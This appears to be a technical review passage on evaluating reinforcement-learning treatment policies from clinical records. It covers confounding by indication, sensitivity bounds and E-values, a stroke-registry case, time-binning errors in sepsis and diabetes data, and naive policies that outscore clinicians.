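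When they estimated the probabilities from simulated records, as a real benchmark must, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong in the sepsis simulator and 9.2% in the random problems. The intervals allow for any effect of unsupported treatments but treat the estimates for supported ones as exact, which a threshold of about 20 patients does not justify. If the true survival rate after a treatment is 80%, the observed rate among 21 patients has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

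Most of the errors were in comparisons between two policies that used only supported treatments. The interval for each such policy has zero width, so the method certifies any difference between them, however small. In the sepsis simulator, 14.4% of these certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 2.7% of other certified comparisons.

The errors can also all be in the same direction. In one setting, with records of 2,000 simulated stays and a threshold of five patients, policies from five methods scored between 0.444 and 0.453 on the benchmark, above a sixth policy at 0.440. Their true values were between 0.364 and 0.422, below the sixth policy's 0.431, and all 89 of their certified wins were wrong. Alif and colleagues suggest that the five methods shared the benchmark's overestimates. Like the winner among 25 dose combinations, the treatments in these policies had been chosen partly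 because errors made them look better, although these treatments met the benchmark's standard of support. Confidence limits that properly allowed for sampling error were too wide to certify any comparison.

Alif and colleagues also built the sepsis benchmark without recording which patients had diabetes. Unsupported treatments then hardly mattered to the best policy, but 43.7% of the certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the benchmark included diabetes status.

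## Can the estimate tell a good treatment from a healthier patient?

In the simulated sepsis benchmark, leaving out whether patients had diabetes made 43.7% of the certified comparisons wrong. Real records leave out far more, including much of what clinicians see at the bedside. If these missing facts affect both treatment and survival, the patients who received one treatment already had different chances of survival from those who received another. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for giving a treatment (its indication) is linked to the outcome.

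In sepsis, sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an analyst who fails to adjust for severity may conclude that treatment raises mortality even when it lowers it.

### A drug with no effect

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and a drug has no effect on survival. Half of the patients are sicker than the others, which clinicians can see at the bedside but do not write down. The clinicians give the drug to 60% of the sicker patients and 40% of the rest.

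| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 200 | 20 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| More ill | 300 | 150 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All patients | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

Within each group, mortality is the same with and without the drug. The analyst sees only the bottom row, where the drug seems to cause eight extra deaths per 100 patients. If clinicians had instead given the drug more often to the healthier half, as they might with a treatment that frail patients tolerate badly, the two mortality figures would swap and the drug would seem to save lives.

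The true mortality under a policy of always giving the drug is 30%, but the usual estimators all give 34%. Clinicians gave the drug to half of these patients, so importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 2. With 170 deaths among the treated patients, the estimate is 2 × 170 / 1,000, or 34%. FQE predicts the treated patients' average mortality, which is also 34%. The doubly robust estimator starts from that prediction, and its corrections add up to zero, so it gives 34% too.

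Double robustness does not help, because the weights and the prediction model lack the same variable, and Namkoong and colleagues point out that neither can correct for the omission. The usual warning signs are also absent, since the effective sample size is 500 out of 1,000 and the estimators agree perfectly. Zhao advises treating such agreement as a diagnostic that does not justify ignoring the assumptions the estimators share.

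More data would make the result more misleading. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for mortality on the drug runs from just under 30% to about 38%, so it barely includes the true value. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval runs from 32.7% to 35.3% and excludes the true value.

If clinicians had recorded severity, the analyst could give the less ill treated patients a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the sicker ones a weight of 1/0.6 = 1.67. The estimate would then be (2.5 × 20 + 1.67 × 150) / 1,000, or 30%. The policy itself never uses severity, since it gives everyone the drug, but the evaluation needs it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study policies that may not use certain recorded facts, such as a patient's socioeconomic circumstances. If $H^X_t$ is the part of the history $H_t$ that the policy may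 use, the correct weight is

$$\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(A_t\mid H^X_t)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid H_t)}$$

The restriction affects only the numerator, but analysts commonly drop the forbidden variables from the data altogether. Kim and colleagues show that this generally brings the bias back.

### Where the pattern appears in real records

Confounding by indication can bias the treatments that a learning algorithm recommends. The sepsis policies of Gottesman and colleagues tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, which clinicians had rarely tried on them.

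The same pattern can make a policy look good in a graph that some studies use, which plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality is often lowest where the two doses match, which seems to support the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew this graph for their learned policy, for random treatment and for no treatment, and got a similar U-shaped curve each time. The three curves were indistinguishable for vasopressors. For the no-treatment policy, the graph only shows that patients on higher doses died more often. The other policies' curves resembled it because most of the dose levels they recommended were far smaller than the largest doses patients received.

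Adjusting for recorded severity may not be enough. Kihun Rhee's stroke-registry study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, includes patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. After adjustment, the stroke recurrence rate was about one percentage point higher in patients who received anticoagulants, which prevent clots, than in those who did not. Rhee does not conclude that anticoagulants cause strokes. The treated patients had more severe strokes initially, averaging 6.8 against 4.2 on the standard severity scale, and the comparison group had only 527 patients.

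### How the error grows with each decision

A hidden cause can influence every treatment decision during a stay. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect. Half of the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and the other half always have a bad outcome. At each of $T$ decisions, the probability of treatment is $\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ for patients with the trait and $1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$ for the others. If $\Gamma = 2$, these probabilities are 59% and 41%.

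Among patients who received treatment at every decision, the share with a good outcome is

$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{\Gamma^{T/2}+1}$$

For $\Gamma = 2$, the share of good outcomes among patients treated at every decision is 59% after one decision, 85% after five and 98.9% after 13. Among patients who never received treatment, the share falls to 1.1% after 13 decisions. Always treating and never treating would each produce good outcomes in 50% of patients, but even unlimited data would not correct these estimates.

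The example is extreme because the trait alone determines the outcome and nothing in the record reflects it. In intensive care, later blood pressure readings and laboratory results would reflect some of the difference between patients, and adjusting for them would remove some of the bias.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

The records cannot show how much a hidden cause influenced treatment. *Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on that influence and calculates the range of values the policy could then have. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as an odds ratio. For any two treatments $a$ and $a'$, and two patients with the same recorded history $h$ but different hidden factors $u$ and $u'$,

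$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u')}\le\Gamma$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden factor has no effect on treatment. If $\Gamma = 2$, one patient's odds of receiving $a$ instead of $a'$ can be at most twice the other's. In the table above, the odds are 60 to 40 for sicker patients and 40 to 60 for the rest, so $\Gamma$ is 2.25.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) uses the same symbol differently. It compares a patient's odds with the average odds for everyone who has the same record, and allows the patient's odds to be up to $\Gamma$ times higher or lower. On this scale, the table has a $\Gamma$ of 1.5. Robustness "up to $\Gamma = 2$" is therefore a stronger claim on this scale, because two patients' odds could differ fourfold.

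With $\Gamma = 1.5$ on their scale, the correct weight of each treated patient in the table could be anywhere from 1.67 to 2.5. The analyst finds the highest possible mortality by giving the patients who died the largest weight, and the lowest by giving them the smallest, adjusting the survivors' weights each time to keep the total at 1,000. Mortality then lies between 28.3% and 42.5% if every patient gets the drug, and between 21.7% and 32.5% if none do. The ranges overlap, so the data no longer show that the drug is harmful, and both ranges include the true value of 30%.

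The ranges separate only if $\Gamma$ is below about 1.31. Namkoong and colleagues call this kind of threshold the *design sensitivity*. A hidden cause that shifted the odds of treatment by less than 31% could not explain the drug's apparent harm, but a stronger one could.

Someone still has to judge how large $\Gamma$ might be. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who make the decisions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, suggest comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. For instance, in research on preventing lung cancer, an unrecorded factor is very unlikely to matter more than smoking. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical survey, recommends trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. But a range can also be narrow because the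 analyst assumed too small a $\Gamma$.

### Why the bounds widen over a stay

If a hidden cause can affect every decision, the uncertainty in the weights multiplies with each one. In the drug example, the largest possible weight for one decision is 1.5 times the smallest. Over 13 such decisions, the largest possible combined weight would be about 195 times the smallest. Kallus and Zhou describe the resulting bounds as "exponentially conservative".

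Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the hidden cause affects only one decision, and that the analyst knows which. They tested the idea on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient, comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. A hidden factor, representing unrecorded illnesses, influenced whether the simulated clinicians gave them. Antibiotics did help, but with $\Gamma = 2$ the ordinary estimates exaggerated the benefit.

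The simplest bound multiplies good outcomes by $1/\Gamma$ and bad ones by $\Gamma$. Namkoong and colleagues' tighter bound also requires the hidden cause's effects to balance across patients, much as the weights in the drug example had to add up to 1,000. In data they generated with $\Gamma = 5$, the tighter bound showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. The simple bound showed this only up to 1.75, so it was too wide to identify the better policy at the true value of 5.

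In another simulation, of treatment for autistic children who spoke very little, the ordinary estimate was higher for the worse of two policies when $\Gamma = 2$. The better policy used a speech-generating device throughout. The worse one began with language therapy and added the device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The sensitivity analysis showed that confounding alone could explain the worse policy's apparent advantage.

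Assuming a single confounded decision is plausible for the first dose of antibiotics, if later care follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. The assumption is harder to defend for fluids and vasopressors, which clinicians adjust repeatedly and for which the guideline leaves room for judgement. Namkoong and colleagues say that extending the method to even two to five confounded decisions would require new mathematics. They also found that lack of overlap became a problem beyond ten steps.

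Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every decision. Like Liu and colleagues, they reweight conditions instead of whole trajectories, and their bounds stay informative however long the process runs. But they assume that earlier treatments do not influence the hidden factor. Hidden organ damage from too much fluid would violate this assumption, because an earlier treatment would have caused the damage, and the damage would affect later treatments. Kallus and Zhou tested the method on a two-state random walk and a nine-square grid, not on patients.

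Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, asked why the two approaches reach such different conclusions. Bounds can remain useful over a long period if a new hidden factor arises by chance at each step, such as an earthquake that disrupts oil supplies in one quarter. If the same factor persists, the bounds become extremely wide. Bruns-Smith considers them too wide for practical use even when confounding affects only one step, a more pessimistic view than Namkoong and colleagues took of their simulations. In medicine, hidden factors almost always persist. A patient's socioeconomic status, for example, rarely changes between hospital visits.

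Bruns-Smith and Zhou later developed bounds for FQE-style methods that allow the hidden factor to depend on the patient's current recorded condition, but not otherwise on the past. If this assumption holds, the current recorded condition and treatment should predict the next condition as well as the full history does, which analysts can check in the data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a diabetes model that describes patients only by their long-term blood glucose. The model omits kidney function, which then becomes a hidden cause because it affects both the treatment doctors choose and the patient's later health. If the check fails and analysts are mainly worried about persistent factors, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise measuring more about the patients or using a different kind of model instead of the bounds.

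Even where the assumptions hold, Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity analysis to guide further investigation, data collection or investment in a randomised trial, not to replace them.

### What an E-value covers

Many medical papers summarise sensitivity to hidden causes in one number, the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. It applies to a risk ratio, $RR$, such as mortality with a treatment divided by mortality without it. For a ratio above 1,

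$$E = RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome, after adjusting for the recorded variables, to explain the whole effect. If the observed risk ratio ($RR$) is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. In the drug example, $RR$ is 34/26 = 1.31, which gives an E-value of 1.94. A hidden cause with a weaker link to either the treatment or the outcome can suffice if its link to the other is stronger. Severe illness was only 1.5 times as common among patients given the drug, but it made death five times as likely, which was enough to create the entire apparent effect.

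A low E-value is a clear warning that a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome could explain the result. One study of when to start vasopressin had an E-value of 1.46, which a moderately strong hidden cause could reach. Even a high E-value addresses only such causes, not chance, extrapolation error, missing outcomes or a badly chosen reward. The formula also compares two treatments rather than two long sequences of decisions.

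### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* puts an apparently successful treatment policy through a series of checks. Rhee used a registry of stroke patients from 20 large South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Doctors chose treatment twice for each patient, in the acute phase and at discharge, from six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins.

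The main outcome is disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward is the negative of this score divided by six, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for little or no disability. The reward also includes a term for early change in stroke severity, but about 80% of records lack this measurement.

Rhee designed 14 rewards and tested five families of learning algorithm, though not in every combination. In the initial comparison, which used the same reward for all five families, none produced a policy with a clear advantage over physicians. One family's policy was significantly worse, and FQE was unavailable for another. The later comparison of rewards used only conservative Q-learning (CQL). The table shows the difference between the learned policy's value and the physicians', averaged over 15 FQE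 runs.

| Reward | Estimated advantage | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis removed from the three-month outcome | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Prognosis removed from the outcome but not from the penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 | not reported |
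| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |

To remove prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts other than treatment, then based the reward on whether the patient did better or worse than predicted. The policy's advantage was then no longer distinguishable from zero. The advantage fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004 when the outcome was disability after one year, in 35,744 patients from the same registry.

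All these effects are small. Rhee takes one point on the Rankin scale, which corresponds to 0.167 in value, as the smallest clinically important difference. The largest three-month estimate, +0.0101, is about 0.06 of a Rankin point.

The result for the standard reward, with a p-value of 0.048, would also lose statistical significance under either of two common corrections. With 14 rewards, a conventional correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below 0.0036, which the reward with the early-worsening penalty still meets. The 15 runs also share training patients, and Rhee notes that a common correction for this widens the standard error by about 12%, enough to raise the standard reward's p-value above 0.05.

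No other estimator could confirm the advantage. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, and the largest importance weight was about $10^{15}$, even though each patient had only two decisions. This was partly because the policy recommended anticoagulants alone far more often than physicians did, who chose that option for 2.5% of patients. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from FQE by 0.055, eight times the advantage itself. The algorithms' own values were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates, so a study that relied on them would have reported a far larger benefit.

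### What the stroke result does and does not explain

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Sicker patients receive different treatment and have worse outcomes, so a reward based on the raw outcome partly measures how ill they were on arrival. On this account, the estimate attributes differences in outcome to the policy when they come from the patients' prognosis.

This cannot be the whole explanation. A patient's prognosis on arrival, $f(X_0)$, is the same whichever policy then chooses the treatment. Subtracting it from the outcome $Y$ lowers both policies' true values equally and leaves the difference unchanged:

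$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[Y-f(X_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[Y-f(X_0)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[Y]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[Y]$$

If FQE had adjusted fully for recorded severity, removing prognosis would not have changed a given policy's advantage. The advantage may have fallen because FQE adjusted for severity imperfectly, which would be ordinary confounding by indication through a recorded variable. But the adjusted reward also dropped the extra death penalty and the bonus for little disability. The policy seems to have changed too, since the effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5%.

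The last two rows of the table offer a cleaner comparison because their rewards differ only by a prediction made from facts known on arrival. That difference should change neither a given policy's true advantage nor which policy is best. Yet the estimate moved from −0.0065 to +0.0025, a shift larger than the original advantage of +0.0069. The shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.279), which suggests that learning and estimation errors were about as large as the effect. The study therefore gives strong reason to distrust the original advantage, but weaker evidence about what produced it.

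Adjusting for prognosis might also hide some real benefit. Patients' characteristics partly predict their treatment, so a model that predicts outcomes from those characteristics can absorb part of the treatment's effect. Rhee added effects of known size to simulated outcomes and found that the adjustment removed 24% to 26% of their size. A theoretical calculation gave 27%. Correcting the estimate of +0.0033 for a 27% loss raises it to about +0.0045, or 0.03 of a point on the Rankin scale.

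The reward with the early-worsening penalty had an E-value of 18.37, which Rhee presents as evidence that a result can pass this check and still be wrong. But this E-value is not a standard one. Policy values are not risks, so Rhee replaced the risk ratio with

$$\widehat{RR}=\exp\!\left(\frac{|\text{estimated advantage}|}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

Dividing by the standard error makes the E-value depend on the precision of the estimate. The same advantage of +0.0101 has an E-value of 35.79 or 302.43 under other assumptions about how many of the 15 runs count as independent. An ordinary E-value depends on the size of the effect, which is tiny here. For continuous outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding suggest an approximate conversion that uses the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. With a standard deviation of 1.7 Rankin points, it gives an E-value of roughly 1.2. By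 that measure, a weak hidden cause could explain the whole advantage, and the result never passed the check.

The study covers one registry of large Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for a policy to improve care. The study is also a weak test of sequential treatment, because 98.3% of the recorded features were practically the same at both decisions. Rhee works for JLK, a medical AI company.

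About 4,900 otherwise eligible patients had no three-month outcome on record, and their strokes were more severe, with an average severity score of 6.8 compared with 4.0 for the patients in the analysis. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) studies a related bias in which the outcome affects whether anyone records it, as when patients whose symptoms are getting worse skip a questionnaire. Its method estimates the missing outcome from the patient's next recorded condition, so it can help only when the hospital keeps recording that condition after the missed report.

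## How much does the estimate depend on how the data were prepared and where they came from?

Some reasons for a treatment are never recorded, and others are lost when researchers prepare the data. Hospital staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but most learning methods require one condition, one treatment and one result per step. In a process called *binning*, researchers therefore divide each stay into equal intervals, average the measurements in each and combine the doses. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data in time. Sepsis researchers usually use four-hour intervals, as did 11 of the 13 earlier studies that Sun and Tang list.

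### One glucose spike, two wrong records

Suppose a patient on an insulin infusion has a steady glucose level of 7 mmol/L until noon. At 13:00 it reaches 13, above the usual upper limit of 10. At 13:14 a nurse doubles the infusion from 2 to 4 units an hour, and glucose falls to 10 at 14:00 and 8 at 15:00. Averaging over the four hours from noon reduces this to a glucose level of 9.5 and an infusion rate of about 3.4 units an hour. The analyst then has to decide which condition prompted the treatment.

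| | Condition | Treatment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Glucose 13 | Insulin doubled | Glucose fell to 8 |
| Condition taken from the interval before | Glucose 7 | Insulin raised | Glucose rose to 9.5 |
| Condition taken from the same interval | Glucose 9.5, partly measured after the change | Insulin raised | Glucose in the next interval |

If the patient's condition is taken from the previous interval, the glucose spike appears to come after the insulin it prompted. In the data given to a learning algorithm, clinicians would appear to have raised insulin when glucose was normal, and glucose would appear to have risen afterwards. Frost and colleagues call this a causal inversion. Averaging also hides the spike, because the average of 9.5 is within the normal range.

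If the patient's condition is taken from the same time interval as the dose, it includes readings from after the dose changed, so the policy learns to respond to information that nobody had when the dose was chosen. *Off by a Beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) examines this misalignment.

The misalignment can make an effective drug look useless. Suppose 200 patients have low blood pressure at the start of an interval, and 100 of them get a vasopressor. Pressure recovers within the interval in 60 of the patients who get the drug and 30 of those who don't. With or without the drug, 90% of patients whose pressure recovers survive, as do 40% of the rest. Survival is therefore 70% with the drug and 55% without it.

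If the analyst uses the interval's average pressure as the condition, 90 patients appear to have normal pressure and 110 low pressure. Within each group, survival is the same with and without the drug, because the average pressure already reflects the drug's benefit. Importance sampling and FQE would both estimate 62.5% survival whether the policy is to always give the drug or never give it. A test set of 200 more patients, prepared the same way, would give the same estimates.

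The recommended precaution is to take the patient's condition from the preceding interval, as Sun and Tang do. But this reverses cause and effect when a reading and the adjustment it prompted fall in the same interval. Frost and colleagues measured how often that happens in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, using 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the infusion after a high reading and 2,049 in which they lowered or stopped it after a low one. More than 70% of these pairs were reversed. The share was high with one-hour intervals and grew with longer ones.

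The median delay between a high reading and a staff response is 14 minutes. If high readings are equally likely at any moment, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour interval 77% of the time and in the same four-hour interval 94% of the time. The count covers only insulin. The order of a fall in blood pressure and the vasopressor change that follows it could be reversed in the same way, but how often would depend on how fast clinicians react.

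### Patients who become indistinguishable

Binning also merges patients who were different. A patient whose glucose spiked to 13 and one who stayed at 9.5 all afternoon now have the same recorded condition. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when such merging matters for a single decision. The policy's value can still be determined if, for each treatment $a$, the ratio $\pi_e(a\mid h)/\pi_b(a\mid h)$ is the same for every history $h$ that shares a record. Otherwise the value can be ambiguous. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the range of possible values within a record can be as wide as

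$$\Omega=\min_{c}\,\max_{h}\,\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid h)\left|\frac{\pi_e(a\mid h)}{\pi_b(a\mid h)}-c_a\right|$$

The numbers $c_a$, one for each treatment, are the best single substitutes for the differing ratios.

Suppose half the patients with an average of 9.5 had a spike and half were steady. Clinicians raised insulin in half of each group. Half the patients who got more insulin did well, and so did half of those who did not. A new policy would raise insulin only after a spike. The records are consistent with extra insulin helping every patient with a spike and harming every steady one, in which case all patients would do well under the policy. They are equally consistent with the reverse, in which case none would. The formula gives $\Omega = 1$, which is the whole scale, and more patients would not narrow it.

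The estimate can also be wrong for a policy that uses only the average. If clinicians raised insulin for 90% of patients with a spike and 10% of steady ones, the ratios for a policy of always raising it are 1.1 and 10, respectively. The spike is then a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome because the analyst's averaging removed it, even though the hospital recorded it.

### A trial on virtual patients

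To measure how much binning harms a policy, Frost and colleagues used the approved simulator of type 1 diabetes, with ten simulated adults, ten adolescents and ten children. They modified it so that each insulin decision lasted a random time between ten minutes and two hours. In place of a clinician, they used a program deliberately kept below its best performance, which generated ten million recorded steps.

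They prepared these records in four ways. One version kept the original decision times, one treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and the other two averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour intervals. On each version they trained policies by imitation, by conservative Q-learning (CQL) and by implicit Q-learning, which also keeps a policy close to the recorded treatments. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination of data version and method, then tested the policies on six virtual patients excluded from the training data.

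With the original timings, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results worsened steadily as the intervals lengthened to ten minutes, two hours and four hours. Every policy trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician, and performance fell by as much as 60% compared with the original timings. The pattern was similar in a simple navigation task, in which the program has to cross a grid without falling into lava.

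FQE did not reveal the failure, because on the binned records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions for the two Q-learning methods were reasonably accurate with the original timings and with ten-minute steps. The policies trained with ten-minute steps were still mediocre, probably because they were trained as if they could make another decision ten minutes later, when a dose might run for two hours.

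The alternative is to keep the real decision times and adjust the Bellman update for them:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, and $r$ is the sum of the discounted rewards in between. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten minutes, a reward two hours away counts for 0.99¹², or about 89%, of its full value. Frost and colleagues used this *semi-Markov* form throughout. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed such methods for decisions at irregular times, but only one of the 50 studies in the review modelled irregular timing explicitly.

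The 60% figure probably does not carry over to sepsis. Simulated decisions lasted 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour interval combined nearly four of them, and the simulator tracked little besides glucose, insulin, meals and time of day. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple record may exaggerate the loss from binning. The simulated decision times were also random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues did not test methods that learn a model of the patient. The mechanism behind FQE's error carries over better, because it requires only that the policy and the evaluation be built on the same distorted records.

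### Changing the length of a step

Sun and Tang tested the effect of step length on real sepsis records, where the policies' true values are unknown. They prepared 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III in steps of one, two, four and eight hours, trained batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) policies at each length, and evaluated them on test data at all four lengths. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0 and did not discount in the evaluation, so a value is a survival percentage. Clinicians' care had a value of 94.09. The table gives the results for policies trained on four-hour steps, using the more stable of two training methods.

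| Step length in the test data | WIS estimate | 95% interval | ESS | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97.58 | 94.03 to 99.39 | 26 | 94.11 |
| 2 hours | 91.35 | 85.93 to 95.94 | 45 | 95.43 |
| 4 hours | 94.92 | 92.53 to 96.73 | 162 | 95.30 |
| 8 hours | 92.66 | 90.72 to 94.78 | 311 | 96.66 |

WIS rates these policies above clinicians with steps of one and four hours and below them with steps of two and eight. FQE rates all four above clinicians, and its highest value is at a step length where WIS gives one of its lowest. Sun and Tang selected a separate policy for each step length, so the policy changes along with the step length. Every WIS interval includes the clinicians' value of 94.09. Three of the four FQE figures fall outside their own reported 95% intervals, so small differences between the FQE figures mean little.

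For the same patients, the effective sample size (ESS) is twelve times as large with eight-hour steps as with one-hour steps, because each stay has fewer decisions. An analyst who chose the step length to maximize ESS would therefore prefer long steps, which blur the order of events most.

Long intervals in the test data also hide differences between policies. Four-hour data do not record how the patient changed within each interval, so an evaluation of an hourly policy has to repeat the policy's first recommendation for all four hours. Policies trained with one-, two-, four- and eight-hour intervals all had the same FQE value when tested on the same data: 95.30 on four-hour data and 96.66 on eight-hour data.

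Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall. The evidence for better performance is modest because the intervals are wide and they set the effective sample size thresholds by hand for each step length. They also note that the policies' treatment choices differed substantially from clinicians'. The results support their broader point, that researchers should test and justify their choice of step length, more strongly than they support any particular length.

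### Random treatment above clinicians

The choice of reward and estimator can matter as much as the timing. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis data in *Position*, a paper calling for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions. They used nine measures, 13 patient groups and three rewards, for 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies were deliberately naive, such as random treatment, no drugs, or the highest dose for everyone.

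The table shows some of the results for the whole test set. The reward is based on NEWS2, a standard early-warning score. Each step subtracts more from the return the sicker the patient is, and death subtracts an extra point, so the best possible return is 0. The clinicians' average return was −4.39. The last column shows how closely each policy's choices match the clinicians', on a scale from 0 to 1.

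| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust | Match with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Highest dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |

Random treatment has a higher WIS estimate than the clinicians, the policy that imitates them, and CQL. Another naive policy has the highest WIS estimate, −3.78. Under the doubly robust estimator, giving everyone the highest dose ranks second of the ten policies, and all ten score far above the clinicians. A value of −0.14 would mean patients were hardly ill at any point in their stay. The deep Q-network, a basic learning method with no safeguard against overestimating the value of treatments, scores well on both estimators but almost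 never chooses the treatment that clinicians chose.

The methods ranked differently under other rewards. The deep Q-network came first most often with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did when the reward was based only on survival or death. When the reward tracked organ failure and blood lactate, imitation came first more often than any of the reinforcement learning policies. Reporting only one reward and one estimator could have made any of these three methods look like the best.

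Luo and colleagues applied a standard calibration correction to their model of clinicians' choices, but it pushed more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which made the largest importance weights even larger. Some naive policies still outscored the clinicians under every reward. Raghu and colleagues had found that a well-calibrated model of clinicians' behaviour reduces error, but a correction that improves probabilities on average may do little to improve them for the rare treatments that produce the largest weights.

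Luo and colleagues see more promise in certain groups of patients. Among those who recovered quickly but whose scores fluctuated, CQL had a WIS estimate of −1.90, compared with −3.41 for clinicians. But the estimate for random treatment was also higher than the clinicians', at −3.14. The researchers defined the group by how patients' scores changed during the stay, which partly depends on treatment and cannot be known at admission. They suggest that later work group patients by their initial condition.

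These experiments cover one data set, and nobody knows the policies' true values. We can safely assume that random treatment is worse than treatment by intensive-care doctors, so naive policies provide an easy check on an evaluation. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the evaluation is reliable, because an estimator can rank random treatment last and still overrate a plausible policy.

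### Why new patients do not expose the fault

Testing a policy on separate patients guards against errors from chance outcomes, which differ between the training and test sets. It does not guard against errors from binning, misaligned conditions or a poorly chosen reward, because these affect both sets in the same way.

Frost and colleagues' evaluation had this weakness even though it used separate patients. They trained the FQE models on the training records, then applied them to the starting conditions of virtual patients not used in training. The predictions were still far too high on binned data, because the policy, the FQE model and the test records all used the same binning. The stroke policy had a similar problem. Its original evaluation used the same reward as its training, and its advantage disappeared once Rhee removed prognosis from the reward.

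An evaluation can detect such a fault only if some part of it is free of the fault. Frost and colleagues ran the policies in a simulator that kept the irregular timings. Without a simulator, an analyst can use the original time stamps to count how often a treatment comes before the measurement that prompted it. Repeating the evaluation with another interval or reward is weaker evidence, because two flawed versions may agree.

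### Another hospital, another year

Researchers can select different groups of patients from the same database. In MIMIC-III sepsis data, 21% of patients died in the study by Gottesman and colleagues, 15.2% in the test set of Pei and colleagues, and 5.9% in that of Sun and Tang. Different definitions of death probably explain part of the variation. Sun and Tang count patients as survivors if they are alive at discharge or at the end of a record that covers at most 80 hours. Luo and colleagues used death in hospital instead of death within 90 days, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. They also removed patients with gaps in their records, because earlier work had treated the intervals on either side of a gap as consecutive. Estimates from studies that differ in these ways are not comparable, even if each is correct for its own patients.

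An estimate from one hospital may not hold at another, because importance weighting assumes that patients' starting conditions and responses to treatment stay the same. Suppose a policy lowers mortality among moderately ill patients from 5% to 4% but raises it among critical patients from 50% to 52%. In a hospital where 20% of patients are critical, overall mortality falls from 14% to 13.6%. In one where half are critical, it rises from 27.5% to 28%.

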